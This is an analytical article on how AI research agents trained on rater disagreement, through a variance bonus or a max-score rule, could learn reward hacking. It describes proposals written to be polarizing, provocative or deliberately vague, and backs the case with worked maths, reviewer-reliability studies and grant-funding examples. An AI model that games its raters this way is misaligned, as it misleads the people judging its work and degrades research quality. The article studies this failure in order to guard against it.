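# Controversy-seeking in AI research agents rewarded for rater disagreement

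## Why anyone would reward an AI for dividing its raters

Controversy-seeking is a possible failure of AI agents that write research proposals. Several experts rate each proposal, a formula combines their ratings into a single number called the reward, and training changes the agent so that its later proposals get higher rewards. If the formula gives higher rewards when the raters disagree, the agent may learn to write proposals that divide them but are no better as research.

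Averaging raters' scores favours proposals that nobody minds, so a valuable idea that divides experts can rank low. One way to correct this is to add a bonus for disagreement, and another is to count only the highest score. The worry is that an agent trained with either formula would learn to provoke more disagreement instead of producing better ideas.

### Why the scores matter so much

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. A leading plan is to hand a growing share of that work to AI agents. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sketches a late stage of this plan in which agents propose research directions and invent metrics, while humans judge the output and allocate resources, much as a funding body does.

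Alignment research is hard to judge. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguish crisp tasks, such as a proof or a piece of code, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from fuzzy tasks, where reasonable experts may differ. Researchers who try to make AI more capable can mostly check their progress quickly by running a benchmark after each change. Alignment researchers need to know whether a deployed model will misbehave, but they can't safely deploy a dangerous model to find out. They use indirect measures instead, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and someone has to judge how well these indicate what a deployed model would do. Bowkis and colleagues count choosing research directions among the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

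Some alignment work can be scored with benchmarks instead of a panel of experts. In a 2026 project for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents devise training methods against ten alignment failures. Public benchmarks already measure many failures of this kind, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) is optimistic about empirical alignment research, which looks like normal science, but less so about conceptual research, where the main check is that humans think about it. There is little besides raters' scores to recommend a conceptual proposal or an experiment that nobody has run yet.

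The usual method for turning scores into behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) breaks it into three steps. People evaluate a sample of the AI's outputs; a second model, the reward model, learns to imitate their evaluations; and training then adjusts the AI towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. When the raters are experts, the reward model saves a great deal of expensive reading. But to reward disagreement, it would have to predict either each rater's score or the spread of the scores, because a single predicted average doesn't show how much the raters disagree.

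### A mean, a bonus and a maximum

Suppose four raters score two proposals from 1 to 10. Proposal A is a competent extension of an existing safety test, and all four give it a 6. Proposal B attacks an assumption that half the field holds, and it gets 9, 9, 2 and 2. A wins with a mean of 6 to B's 5.5, although no rater is enthusiastic about A and two think B is outstanding.

Write x₁, …, xₙ for the scores and m for their mean. The variance bonus sets the reward at

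R = m + λs, where s = √[((x₁ − m)² + … + (xₙ − m)²) / n].

Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically lie from their mean, and λ (lambda) is a number the designer chooses, zero or greater. The name is a little loose because the formula adds the standard deviation rather than its square, the variance, which keeps the bonus in the same units as the scores. When λ is zero, the reward is just the mean. Proposal A has s = 0 and B has s = 3.5, so at λ = 0.5 B's reward is 7.25 and A's is 6, which moves B ahead of A.

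The champion rule is simpler:

R = max(x₁, …, xₙ).

Only the highest score counts, so B earns 9 and A earns 6. Research funders have taken an interest in such rules for human applicants, for whom the problem is milder.

A hostile rater's low score doesn't affect the reward under the champion rule, but it can raise the reward under the variance bonus. A lower bottom score widens the spread, and with a large enough λ the larger bonus outweighs the loss in the mean.

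### How much experts disagree

Either remedy is worth the trouble only if experts often disagree, and they do. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison published a study that closely replicated grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research. They examined how 43 reviewers had rated the same 25 applications and found no agreement on quality, in either the scores or the written critiques. The university's account, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, reports that each reviewer was consistent from one application to the next, but that reviewers differed in how they converted a number of weaknesses into a score, which helps explain the disagreement.

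According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, every application in the sample had actually won NIH money, some at once and the rest after revision. So the reviewers in the experiment could not sort the excellent applications from the good ones. They might well have agreed about hopeless applications if Pier's team had included some.

Wider samples still show plenty of disagreement. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and estimated the reliability of a single review at between 0.18 and 0.29, where 1 would mean that scores depend only on the application. Reaching the conventional threshold of 0.75 would take at least eight independent reviewers per application, and well over ten at some funders.

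Bare research ideas, which are what an agent would submit, may be even harder to agree on. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), language technology researchers scored ideas written by humans and by AI. The study split the reviewers into two halves and checked whether one half's best and worst quarter of ideas matched the other half's judgement. They matched 56.1% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The same measure gave 66.0% and 71.9% for submissions to two large machine-learning conferences. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) analysed expert novelty scores for 98 ideas and found that two experts came within one point of each other on a ten-point scale only 49.1% of the time. About half of all pairs therefore differed by two points or more, even without an agent trying to divide them.

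### One number, several causes

Some of this spread comes from substantive disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers with specialist knowledge disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, although they had predicted that the specialists would agree more. One explanation the study offers is that expertise makes people more aware of issues on which informed reviewers legitimately differ. The variance bonus is meant to find this kind of disagreement.

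Some disagreement between raters is due to chance. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, reviewers who rescored the same material after two weeks matched their earlier scores only moderately well. A rater who would give a proposal a 7 one day and a 5 another adds to the spread without objecting to the proposal.

Unclear writing is a third cause of disagreement. Habitual strictness explains little. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that correcting for each reviewer's leniency or severity would reduce disagreement by roughly 1.5%, which fits poorly with the Wisconsin picture of reviewers who each convert weaknesses into points differently. They trace much more of the disagreement to how a particular reviewer reads a particular application. They advise applicants to state their aims and tie them explicitly to the published criteria, which leaves reviewers less room to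 diverge. An agent that gets a bonus for variance therefore has a reason to leave its aims and their link to the criteria unclear.

Hesselberg and colleagues concede that their measure of spread "cannot separate justified from unjustified divergence". The standard deviation has the same limitation. Scores of 9, 9, 2 and 2 yield the same reward whether the raters disagreed about a deep question, scored carelessly or understood the proposal in two different ways. The raters' reasons would distinguish these cases, but neither formula uses them.

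### What training adds

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that the designers did not intend. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for visible cleanliness and hides the trash. Rewards based on human ratings can also be hacked. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand trained on the judgements of people who saw only flat images. It learned to place itself between the viewer and the object instead of reaching for the object, which looked the same from the viewer's angle.

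A funder who applies the variance bonus once, to a hundred proposals that people have already written, changes only their ranking. The proposals with the widest spread of ratings move up, and raters disagree about them for the usual reasons, including good ones. Training an agent on the bonus also changes what gets written. The agent writes a batch of proposals, receives its rewards, and becomes more likely to write whatever the more highly rewarded proposals had in common. If vague proposals received slightly more reward than clear ones, the next batch will be slightly vaguer, and the process repeats. This can happen without the agent planning to deceive anyone. Human applicants also learn what their funders like, but each of them gets only a handful of attempts over several years.

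Bowkis and colleagues make a parallel argument about errors. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones they miss. Similarly, an agent rewarded for disagreement would probably settle on whatever kind of disagreement its raters fail to recognise as empty. Effort probably matters too, because it is easier to write a sentence with two readings than to find an insight that divides competent experts. Nobody seems to have measured how large that difference is for any actual agent.

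### Three ways to split a panel

An agent could widen the spread by at least three routes. The proposals below are invented.

A polarizing proposal gets very high scores from some raters and very low scores from others. An example is "For the next two years, stop all behavioural testing for deception and put the money into finding its signature inside the network." Raters who trust methods for reading a network's internals might give it a 9, and raters who think those methods are immature might give it a 2. It could be a contested but sound proposal, the kind these rewards are meant to save from rejection. The reward becomes a problem when the agent has learned which questions divide raters and keeps returning to the same one with nothing new to say.

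A provocative proposal draws stronger reactions than its content warrants. Suppose a proposal opens with "Safety evaluations are theatre. We will show that the field has been fooling itself," and then plans to rerun three published evaluations with the questions reworded. The work is useful but modest, and if the proposal described it plainly, every rater might give it a six. The provocative opening delights a rater who has long suspected as much and annoys another who built one of the three evaluations.

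An ambiguous proposal gets different scores because raters find different claims in it. Suppose an agent writes, "We will use the consistency of a model's answers to establish its alignment." One rater takes this to mean that inconsistent answers are a warning sign worth checking, which is sensible. Another takes it to mean that consistent answers prove a model safe, which is false, since a model can be consistently deceptive. Both raters have read the sentence competently, and the agent could end their disagreement by adding one more sentence, but under a variance bonus that would lower its reward. The champion rule also favours leaving the clarification out if the vague version lets at least one rater see a favourite idea in it.

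### Whether anyone has tried it

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a research-writing agent on disagreement among human experts, but the variance bonus has been used elsewhere. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) added a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean in the same way, and simulated robots learned their tasks with less practice and less feedback. The disagreement there was between three reward models trained on feedback from one perfectly consistent scripted teacher. It marked behaviour on which the teacher had given little feedback, and it faded as more came in. Disagreement between two experts with opposed views about deception will not fade just because an agent keeps sending them proposals. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) uses a similar bonus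 for flight. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026), a model that writes questions earns reward when several solver models disagree, but the solvers answer the questions rather than judge their worth.

Other related work does the opposite. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) trains a language model to make news text more engaging while limiting its polarization, and *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* lowers the reward where uncertainty is high.

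The closest thing to a direct test is in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025). To expose weaknesses in reward models, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues trained a language model to write responses that one reward model scored highly and another scored low. It learned to write poor text that the first model still rated well. The gap between the two scores had almost no correlation with quality in ordinary responses (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation in responses from the model trained to widen it (−0.70). This fits the fear about training rather well, because disagreement became a sign of bad text once a model was optimising for it.

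This evidence is weaker than it looks, however. The raters were models, and the objective also rewarded a low score from the second reward model, so part of the link with poor quality was built in. Bukharin and colleagues added the low-score term because maximising disagreement alone might have produced responses that both models liked to different degrees. An agent given a plain variance bonus might likewise produce work that everyone rates well and a few rate very highly. The claim that it would seek controversy instead is a prediction based on how training on rewards works and on cases that only partly resemble this one.

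## A worked example: five raters and three scoring rules

Suppose five raters each score three proposals from 1 to 10. The solid proposal is competent but unsurprising, and everyone gives it a 7. The contested but sound proposal rests on an assumption that three of the raters reject, and it gets 10, 9, 4, 4 and 3. The provocation makes a sweeping accusation on little evidence. Two raters give it a 10, and the other three give it a 1.

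Suppose also that the contested proposal is the most valuable of the three and the provocation the least. A good reward would then rank the contested proposal first. The scores are made up, so the results only illustrate how the formulas behave and don't measure a real panel or agent.

The contested proposal's five scores add up to 30, so their mean is 6. They differ from the mean by 4, 3, −2, −2 and −3. The squares of these differences add up to 42. Dividing by 5 gives 8.4, and the square root of that is the population standard deviation, 2.90. The sample standard deviation divides by 4 instead of 5, which would make every spread here about 12% larger and every threshold for λ correspondingly lower.

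| Proposal | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Highest score | Reward at λ = 0.25 | Reward at λ = 0.5 | Reward at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 0 | 7 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Contested but sound | 10, 9, 4, 4, 3 | 6.0 | 2.90 | 10 | 6.72 | 7.45 | 8.90 |
| Provocation | 10, 10, 1, 1, 1 | 4.6 | 4.41 | 10 | 5.70 | 6.80 | 9.01 |

The mean ranks the solid proposal first and the provocation last by a wide margin. The champion rule ranks the contested proposal above the solid one, but it gives both the contested proposal and the provocation a 10. An agent trained on the champion rule would have no reason to write the better of those two, and provocations are probably easier to write.

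### Which values of λ work

Linton (2016), in *Improving the Peer review process*, applied the Black–Scholes model, a formula for pricing financial options, to scoring research projects. He concluded that the projects reviewers disagree about most should sometimes win even when they don't have the highest average score. Under the variance bonus, λ determines how often that happens.

The contested proposal outscores the solid one when 6 + 2.90λ > 7, or when λ is above about 0.35. The provocation outscores the contested proposal when 4.6 + 4.41λ > 6 + 2.90λ, or when λ is above about 0.93. So the bonus ranks the contested proposal first only when λ is between those two values. Even within that range, it wrongly ranks the provocation above the solid proposal once λ exceeds about 0.54.

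These limits depend entirely on the scores. If the solid proposal had earned straight 8s, λ would have to be above 0.69 for the contested proposal to beat it. If it had earned straight 9s, no λ would work, because the provocation overtakes the contested proposal before the contested proposal's reward reaches 9. And if one more rater had given the provocation a 10, its scores would be 10, 10, 10, 1 and 1, and it would beat the contested proposal at every λ, including zero, because both its mean (6.4) and its spread would be higher. A designer who fixes λ in advance doesn't know which of these situations the agent will produce.

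If the reward were the mean plus k times the variance, rather than k times the standard deviation, the contested proposal would come first only for k between 0.119 and 0.127. Its variance is 8.4 and the provocation's is 19.4, so with squaring the extreme split earns a far larger bonus than the wide one.

In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked 313 biomedical researchers with a record of NIH funding to rank real projects, four at a time. Each project came with thirty randomly assigned scores. On average, the researchers would accept a mean score 0.1 points lower in exchange for an increase of 1 in the variance, so their k was about 0.1. With that weight, the solid proposal scores 7.00, the contested one 6.84 and the provocation 6.54, which is the same order as the plain mean. The experiment measured what researchers would choose to fund and couldn't test whether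 disagreement predicts good research.

Carson and colleagues also checked whether the researchers especially liked scores that fall into two opposed clusters, as the provocation's do. They found no such preference after accounting for variance. The researchers did like positive skew, as when a few scores are very high and the rest are middling. But a bonus for skew wouldn't help here, because the contested proposal and the provocation have almost the same skewness (0.39 and 0.41).

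### When praise lowers the reward

Five 10s have no spread, so they earn a reward of 10 whatever λ is. If one of the five raters gives a 1 instead, the mean falls to 8.2 and the standard deviation rises to 3.6. At λ = 1 the reward is then 11.8, which is more than the agent earns when all five raters give it a 10.

Suppose all five raters agree on a score and one then lowers theirs by d points. The mean falls by d/5 and the standard deviation rises by 2d/5, so the reward goes up whenever λ is above 0.5, regardless of the size of d. At λ = 1, even a drop from 10 to 9 raises the reward.

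The same reasoning works for scores that already differ. If rater i's score rises by a very small amount, the reward changes by

(1/n) × [1 + λ(xᵢ − m)/s]

times that amount. The bracket is negative when the rater's score lies more than s/λ below the mean. A rater that far down helps the agent by scoring even lower. But there is a limit to how far down a single score can be, because no score among n can lie more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from their mean. For five raters the limit is two standard deviations. As long as λ is no greater than 1/√(n − 1), a lower score from anyone can never raise the reward.

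A designer who wants the contested proposal to rank first, and no rater's displeasure to help the agent, has to keep λ between about 0.35 and 0.5. The provocation ranks last throughout that range.

Raters' incentives also become strange when λ is above 0.5. Suppose λ = 1, four raters give a proposal a 10, and the fifth wants to stop it. If the fifth score is x, the reward is 12 − 0.2x, so the fifth rater lowers it most by giving a 10. All these calculations assume that raters report what they think, which isn't a safe assumption once they know the formula. Carson and colleagues mention an earlier account of grant reviewers who inflated the scores of projects they liked and marked down the competition.

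### How many raters an agent should please

Now let the panel be large, with a share p of the raters giving 10 and everyone else giving 1. This is the worst case for the bonus, because at any given mean the spread is widest when every score sits at one end of the scale. The mean is 1 + 9p and the standard deviation is 9√(p(1 − p)), so the reward is

R(p) = 1 + 9p + 9λ√(p(1 − p)).

At the best share for the agent, a slightly larger p no longer changes R. Setting the derivative to zero gives

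1 + λ(1 − 2p) / (2√(p(1 − p))) = 0.

Moving the 1 across and squaring gives λ²(2p − 1)² = 4p(1 − p). The right-hand side equals 1 − (2p − 1)², so (2p − 1)² = 1/(1 + λ²). The solution above one half is the maximum:

p* = ½(1 + 1/√(1 + λ²)).

The best share of enthusiasts is about 95% at λ = 0.5, 85% at λ = 1 and 72% at λ = 2. As λ grows, the mean matters less and the best share approaches one half, the same as when the reward is the spread alone. A panel of five can't match these shares exactly. Its best split is four enthusiasts and one hater for λ between 0.5 and about 2.2, and three enthusiasts and two haters above that.

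With a moderate bonus (λ = 1), an agent that can win raters over has a reason to keep doing so until only about one in seven is hostile. The bonus therefore doesn't push a capable agent towards an evenly divided panel, and its effect is milder than the usual descriptions of controversy-seeking suggest.

An agent that can't please most of the panel can raise its reward by dividing it. At λ = 1, scores of 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1 earn 2.8 + 3.6 = 6.4, which is more than five 6s earn. In the large panel, 24% enthusiasts are enough to match a unanimous 7, compared with 67% under the plain mean. Halving λ to 0.5 raises the required share to 42%. An agent whose honest work would score a 6 or a 7 can therefore earn more by delighting a minority and infuriating everyone else. Early in training, most of an agent's work may well be of that standard.

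### One enthusiast is enough

The champion rule needs a different calculation. Suppose each rater independently has a probability p of being an enthusiast who gives a 10. A rater fails to be one with probability 1 − p, and all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one enthusiast is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of five raters has a 10% chance of giving a 10, the agent has a 41% chance of a perfect reward. At 20%, that rises to 67%. Once one rater has given a 10, the agent's reward is the same whether the other four give 1s or 7s.

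The low scores do matter if none of the raters is an enthusiast, because the reward is then the highest of them. But even if every rater who isn't an enthusiast gives a 1, the expected reward is 1 + 9P. This beats a guaranteed 7 when P is above two thirds, which for five raters means p above about 20%. An agent whose proposals each rater has an 80% chance of hating would therefore get about the same average reward as one that reliably earns 7s, even though its proposals would have an average score of 2.8.

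Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, derived the same formula for a different problem. Several people want what is best, and each can start a project that affects everybody. Each judges the project's value with some random error, and it goes ahead if even one of them overestimates it enough. If its true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, four people are enough to give it about a 50% chance of going ahead. The champion rule works the same way, since one rater's error is enough to secure a high reward. An agent in training can also look for proposals on which such errors are likely, which makes the problem worse.

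### What vagueness earns

Raters' errors don't have to be all or nothing. Suppose each score is the proposal's true quality plus an independent error that follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The average of the five scores is then correct on average, however large σ is. The highest of the five is too high on average, and the excess is

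σ × 5∫ x Φ(x)⁴ φ(x) dx ≈ 1.163σ.

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x, and the integral runs over all x. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the general form of this integral, and a table from the University of Washington lists its value for many panel sizes.

If σ is 1.5 when a proposal is clear, the top score exceeds the true quality by 1.74 points on average. If the agent makes the proposal vaguer and σ doubles to 3, the excess rises to 3.49 points, so the agent gains about 1.7 points without improving the research.

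That figure does not account for the scale's maximum of 10. A proposal with a true quality of 6 would have an expected top score of 9.49 at σ = 3, but its top score would often exceed 10. If every score above 10 counts as a 10, the gain falls to about 1.2 points. The gain is even smaller for better proposals, whose scores have less room to rise, so vagueness helps mediocre proposals most.

The variance bonus also rewards vagueness. The standard deviation of five such scores averages 0.84σ, so doubling the noise from 1.5 to 3 adds about 1.26λ to the average bonus, or 0.6 points at λ = 0.5. The champion rule behaves on pure noise like a variance bonus with λ of about 1.4, well outside the range that worked for the three proposals. The plain mean does not reward vagueness.

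A starting value of 1.5 is realistic. In the novelty ratings that *Navigating Ideation Space* analysed, two experts scoring the same idea differed by 1.80 points on average, which is what normally distributed errors with a σ of about 1.6 would produce. *DeepInstructor* (2026) reports that the highest and lowest scores for a paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, were 3.10 points apart on average. With about four reviewers per paper, that suggests a σ of about 1.5. The gap was 4 points or more for 51.7% of the papers, but the contested proposal's gap of 7 points and the provocation's gap of 9 are still extreme by comparison. The doubling to 3 is an assumption, because nobody seems to have measured how much noise vague writing adds.

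A funder who knows that top scores tend to be too high can set a higher threshold for funding. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much higher in a simple case where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. Someone acting alone should go ahead on any positive estimate, but if four people could each act, they should all wait for an estimate of at least 1. Raising the threshold works when the size of the error is fixed. If a designer subtracted 1.74 points from every top score, an agent would still gain 1.74 points by doubling the noise.

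Researchers who train language models on several reward models at once have mostly chosen more cautious rules. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, scored responses with five reward models and used either the lowest score or the mean minus λ times the variance. These rules reverse the champion rule and the variance bonus, respectively. The researchers used a much larger reward model's scores as the measure of true quality, and deliberately made a quarter of the training labels wrong. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 responses by the average of the five scores, true quality eventually began to fall while the average kept rising. This did not happen with either cautious rule.

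Coste and colleagues explain that the minimum is safe as long as at least one of their five models doesn't overestimate a response. A single overestimate is enough to spoil the maximum. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) still uses a worst-case reward. But Coste and colleagues' five models learned from identical data and differed only in their random starting points and the order of the examples, so their disagreement was mostly error. Experts can disagree for good reasons, and a minimum would give the contested proposal a 3, putting it at an even greater disadvantage than the mean does.

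### Larger panels, correlated raters and costly provocations

The calculations with noise treat scores as points on an evenly spaced scale and errors as independent and equally large for every proposal. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) makes the same common simplifications when it estimates reviewers' noise from ICLR scores, and also requires that the assignment of papers not depend on how reviewers are likely to score them.

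Adding raters makes the mean more reliable. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) puts the reliability of a single ICLR reviewer's score at 0.327 and that of the average score from about four reviewers at 0.663. Under the other two scoring rules, a larger panel makes some of the problems worse.

| Number of raters | λ above which a lower score can raise the reward | Chance of at least one enthusiast if p = 10% | Champion rule: gain from doubling the noise to 3 | Variance bonus at λ = 1: gain from doubling the noise to 3 |
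|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 41% | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 65% | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 0.23 | 88% | 2.8 | 1.4 |

Adding raters harms the champion rule most, because each extra rater is another chance of a 10. The variance bonus rewards noise only slightly more, but the highest safe λ falls, reaching 0.33 with ten raters. If a panel of ten split over the three proposals in the same proportions as the panel of five, the contested proposal would still need a λ of 0.35 to come first, so no safe value would be high enough.

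Raters who share training or opinions tend to make the same errors, and this reduces the gain from vagueness. *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments* (2026) writes equally correlated errors as

√ρ Z₀ + √(1 − ρ) Zᵢ,

where ρ is the correlation between any two raters' errors, Z₀ is a part they all share and Zᵢ is rater i's own part. The shared part moves all the scores together, so it neither widens the spread nor separates the top score from the rest. Only the private part does that, and the expected excess of the top score shrinks from 1.163σ to 1.163σ√(1 − ρ). (Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to get such results for any ρ from the independent case.) At ρ = 0.5 the gain from doubling the noise falls from 1.7 to 1.2 points, and the variance bonus shrinks by the same factor. Vague writing might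 lower ρ as well as raise σ, however, because each rater fills the gaps in their own way, and the agent would then recover part of the loss.

Correlation between raters similarly lowers the chance that at least one will be enthusiastic. If each rater has a 20% chance of liking a proposal, the chance of a perfect reward is 67% when the five react independently but only 20% when they always react alike. But if the panel always includes someone from each side of a known dispute, an agent that writes for one side can count on a 10 under the champion rule and a wide spread of scores under the bonus.

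So far, provocation has carried no penalty apart from the low scores it attracts. Suppose every rater also deducts c points for overheated or unclear writing. The spread stays the same, and the mean and the maximum both fall by c. With a deduction of 1 point, the provocation wouldn't overtake the contested proposal until λ reached about 1.6, instead of 0.93. Under the champion rule, any deduction breaks the tie in the contested proposal's favour, but the provocation still beats the solid proposal until c is above 3. With five independent raters, doubling the noise would still raise the expected reward unless the deduction exceeded 1.7 points under the champion rule, or 0.6 points under the bonus at λ = 0.5.

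All of this requires raters to recognise the provocation and mark it down consistently. The two who gave it a 10 are the least likely to do so, and only their scores matter under the champion rule. Requiring a mean of at least 5 would exclude the provocation even with their two 10s, because its mean is 4.6. The contested proposal, with a mean of 6, would stay in.

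## Grant schemes that favour divided reviewers

Research funders have long had the same trouble with averages. Some people have proposed funding rules like the variance bonus or the champion rule, and a few funders have tried versions of the champion rule with human applicants. Applicants want the money, so it makes sense to ask how they would respond to each scheme once they learned how it turns scores into grants.

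### Funding by variance

In their essay *A Vision of Metascience*, quoted in a 2022 Marginal Revolution post of the same name, Michael Nielsen and Kanjun Qiu suggest that a funder select projects mainly by the variance of reviewers' scores, backing only those that some people love and others hate. They argue that a funder may prefer a modest chance of outstanding success to a high chance of modest success, or may want to fund projects nobody else would, since a project that everyone likes can find money elsewhere.

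Scoring proposals only on the spread of their ratings goes much further than the variance bonus, which still counts the mean. A proposal that gets five 10s earns nothing, so an applicant whose proposal every reviewer likes needs to make some of them rate it lower. Insulting a rival school of thought would be an easy way to do that.

Nielsen and Qiu would also accept kurtosis as the measure, which would have odder effects. Kurtosis is high when a few scores lie far from all the others, and a panel split exactly in half has the lowest kurtosis possible. A single 10 among four 1s has a kurtosis of 3.25, compared with 1.17 for the provocation in the worked example, which had two 10s. An applicant would do best if one reviewer admired the proposal and the rest were hostile to it, or the reverse.

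Linton keeps the average score and adds the spread to it. In a magazine article, Linton describes two schools of cancer research. One believes that tumours stimulate the growth of blood vessels, and the other believes that tumours themselves form a substitute for vessels. If a committee is evenly split between the schools, each school's proposals get high scores from one half and low scores from the other, so they lose to less controversial proposals. Linton wants funders to treat the spread as a sign of a disagreement worth resolving.

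His article doesn't discuss how applicants would respond, and his argument has a gap even if they are all honest. The proposals that split his committee are the ones that take a side. A study designed to test one school's theory against the other's might get respectable scores from reviewers in both schools, so a rule that favours widely spread scores would pass it over. An applicant who understood this would write a partisan proposal instead of proposing the fair test.

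No funder appears to have adopted funding by variance, but Nesta, a British innovation charity, listed it among the surprising ideas of metascience in a piece looking ahead to 2025.

### What scientists say they would fund

Scientists might welcome a mild version of these schemes. In an experiment by Carson and colleagues, biomedical researchers were willing to accept a slightly lower average score for a project in return for more variance in its scores. Each researcher acted as an NIH official, who saw every project's title and could open its abstract. The scores, on a nine-point scale, were invented and unrelated to the abstracts, so applicants could not have caused the disagreement between reviewers.

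The average score still mattered far more than the variance. Raising the average by one standard deviation made a researcher 18 percentage points more likely to choose the project, from a base of 33%, while raising the variance by one standard deviation added 1.8 points. The preference for disagreement was stronger among researchers whose own grants shared more medical subject terms with the project, and it almost disappeared among those whose work was furthest from it. This difference was clear only among researchers who said they always opened the abstracts, so it probably came from understanding the proposals.

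A separate group of 250 researchers chose four projects out of ten and then had to drop one because of a budget cut. They tended to drop a high-variance project. When the budget grew instead, they showed no particular preference for adding a high-variance one. So enthusiasm for projects that divide reviewers weakens when money is short, as it usually is in grant funding.

Carson's team then applied the researchers' preferences to four sets of scores: one they had invented, one from the Wisconsin replication of NIH review, and two from another reviewing experiment. In the abstract, they report that the marginal funding decision would change for 10% of projects, a figure based on the preferences of researchers who were close to the subject. With the whole sample's preferences, it falls to about 5%, though it reached 20% in one of the four sets. Only 9.2% of the scientists the team contacted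 finished either study, and those who did may not be typical.

Two projects both had an average score of 6.3, where 9 is the best score, but one had a variance of 3.3 and the other 9.5. Ranked by average, both are near the 50th percentile. Ranked by the researchers' preferences, the first falls to the 44th percentile and the second rises to the 63rd. Under those preferences, the extra variance makes up for a loss of about 0.6 points in average score, so an applicant would gain from dividing the panel this much only if the average fell by less than that. Most ways of antagonising half a panel also lower the average.

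Carson and colleagues also point out that a funder could approximate these preferences by using variance only to break ties. Controversy would then help an applicant only against others with the same average score. In the Wisconsin data, five applications each averaged 7, and variance would have put one of them first and another last.

None of this tests what would happen if applicants knew the rule, because the scores were fixed before anyone saw them. The researchers favoured disagreement when nobody was trying to provoke it, and they might favour it less after applicants had spent a few years trying to do so.

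### Golden tickets

A golden ticket, or wildcard, lets a reviewer secure money for a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. In effect it is the champion rule with a limit on how often each champion can use it. The best documented version is the Villum Experiment, a Danish programme for risky ideas in the technical and natural sciences. The Villum Foundation set out the rules for its 2025 call, and Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process* fills in the reviewing stage:

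1. Researchers send an expression of interest, and the foundation draws lots to decide who may submit a full proposal.
2. Foundation staff and a working group check that the proposals are eligible. The reviewers get the proposal and the budget, but no names, CVs or letters of support.
3. Three panel members independently rate each proposal for originality, impact and appropriateness. The panel has 21 international members with no connection to Danish research institutions, and they never meet.
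4. Each member may cast one decisive vote for a proposal that they think deserves the highest priority.
5. The foundation ranks the proposals by their scores and tries to fund every one that received a decisive vote.
6. The working group and staff then check the CVs of the highest-ranked applicants for relevant expertise. They can disqualify someone but can't change the order. The board makes the final decision.

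An applicant who knew these rules would write for one reader and worry less about the other two. But that reader has only one vote, so the proposal has to be their favourite of everything they read. The applicant also doesn't know which three of the 21 members will read the proposal, which makes it hard to flatter anyone in particular.

Villum's scheme rewards a proposal for strongly exciting one reviewer, and dividing the panel earns nothing extra. Reviewers don't see each other's scores before voting, so one reviewer's hostility doesn't affect whether an enthusiast uses the vote.

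*Wildcard in the review panel* (Feliciani, 2026), a guide for the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment, distinguishes "postal" wildcards, which reviewers use before they know what the others think, from "panel" wildcards, which they use during or after the discussion. Villum's wildcards are postal, so some will go to proposals that would have won anyway. A reviewer with a panel wildcard can avoid this by saving it for a favourite that the others have turned down.

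In the panel version, hostility from the other reviewers is slightly useful to an applicant with one sure admirer. The admirer has no reason to use a ticket on a project the whole panel likes, but may well use it on one the others want to reject. But Feliciani warns that a reviewer may lose the nerve to use the ticket after learning that everyone else strongly dislikes the project.

### How funders have used the tickets

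There is very little data on these schemes. Science|Business reports that Villum piloted the idea in 2017 and found that a "sizable proportion" of the successful projects would not have won money from a committee that decides by consensus, but the article doesn't give a figure. The pilot also introduced anonymous applications, which may explain some of the difference. The finding doesn't show whether the pilot chose better projects than a consensus committee would have.

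Feliciani names Germany's Volkswagen Foundation as the other funder that uses wildcards in at least some of its calls, but does not describe how they work there. In early 2023 Erwin Gianchandani, head of the new technology directorate at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), told Science|Business that the agency was thinking seriously about using the tickets. He wanted to start with research close to the market, because with basic research it might take 15 to 20 years to see whether the tickets had led the agency to fund better projects. According to Feliciani, the NSF had published no report on its progress by October 2025.

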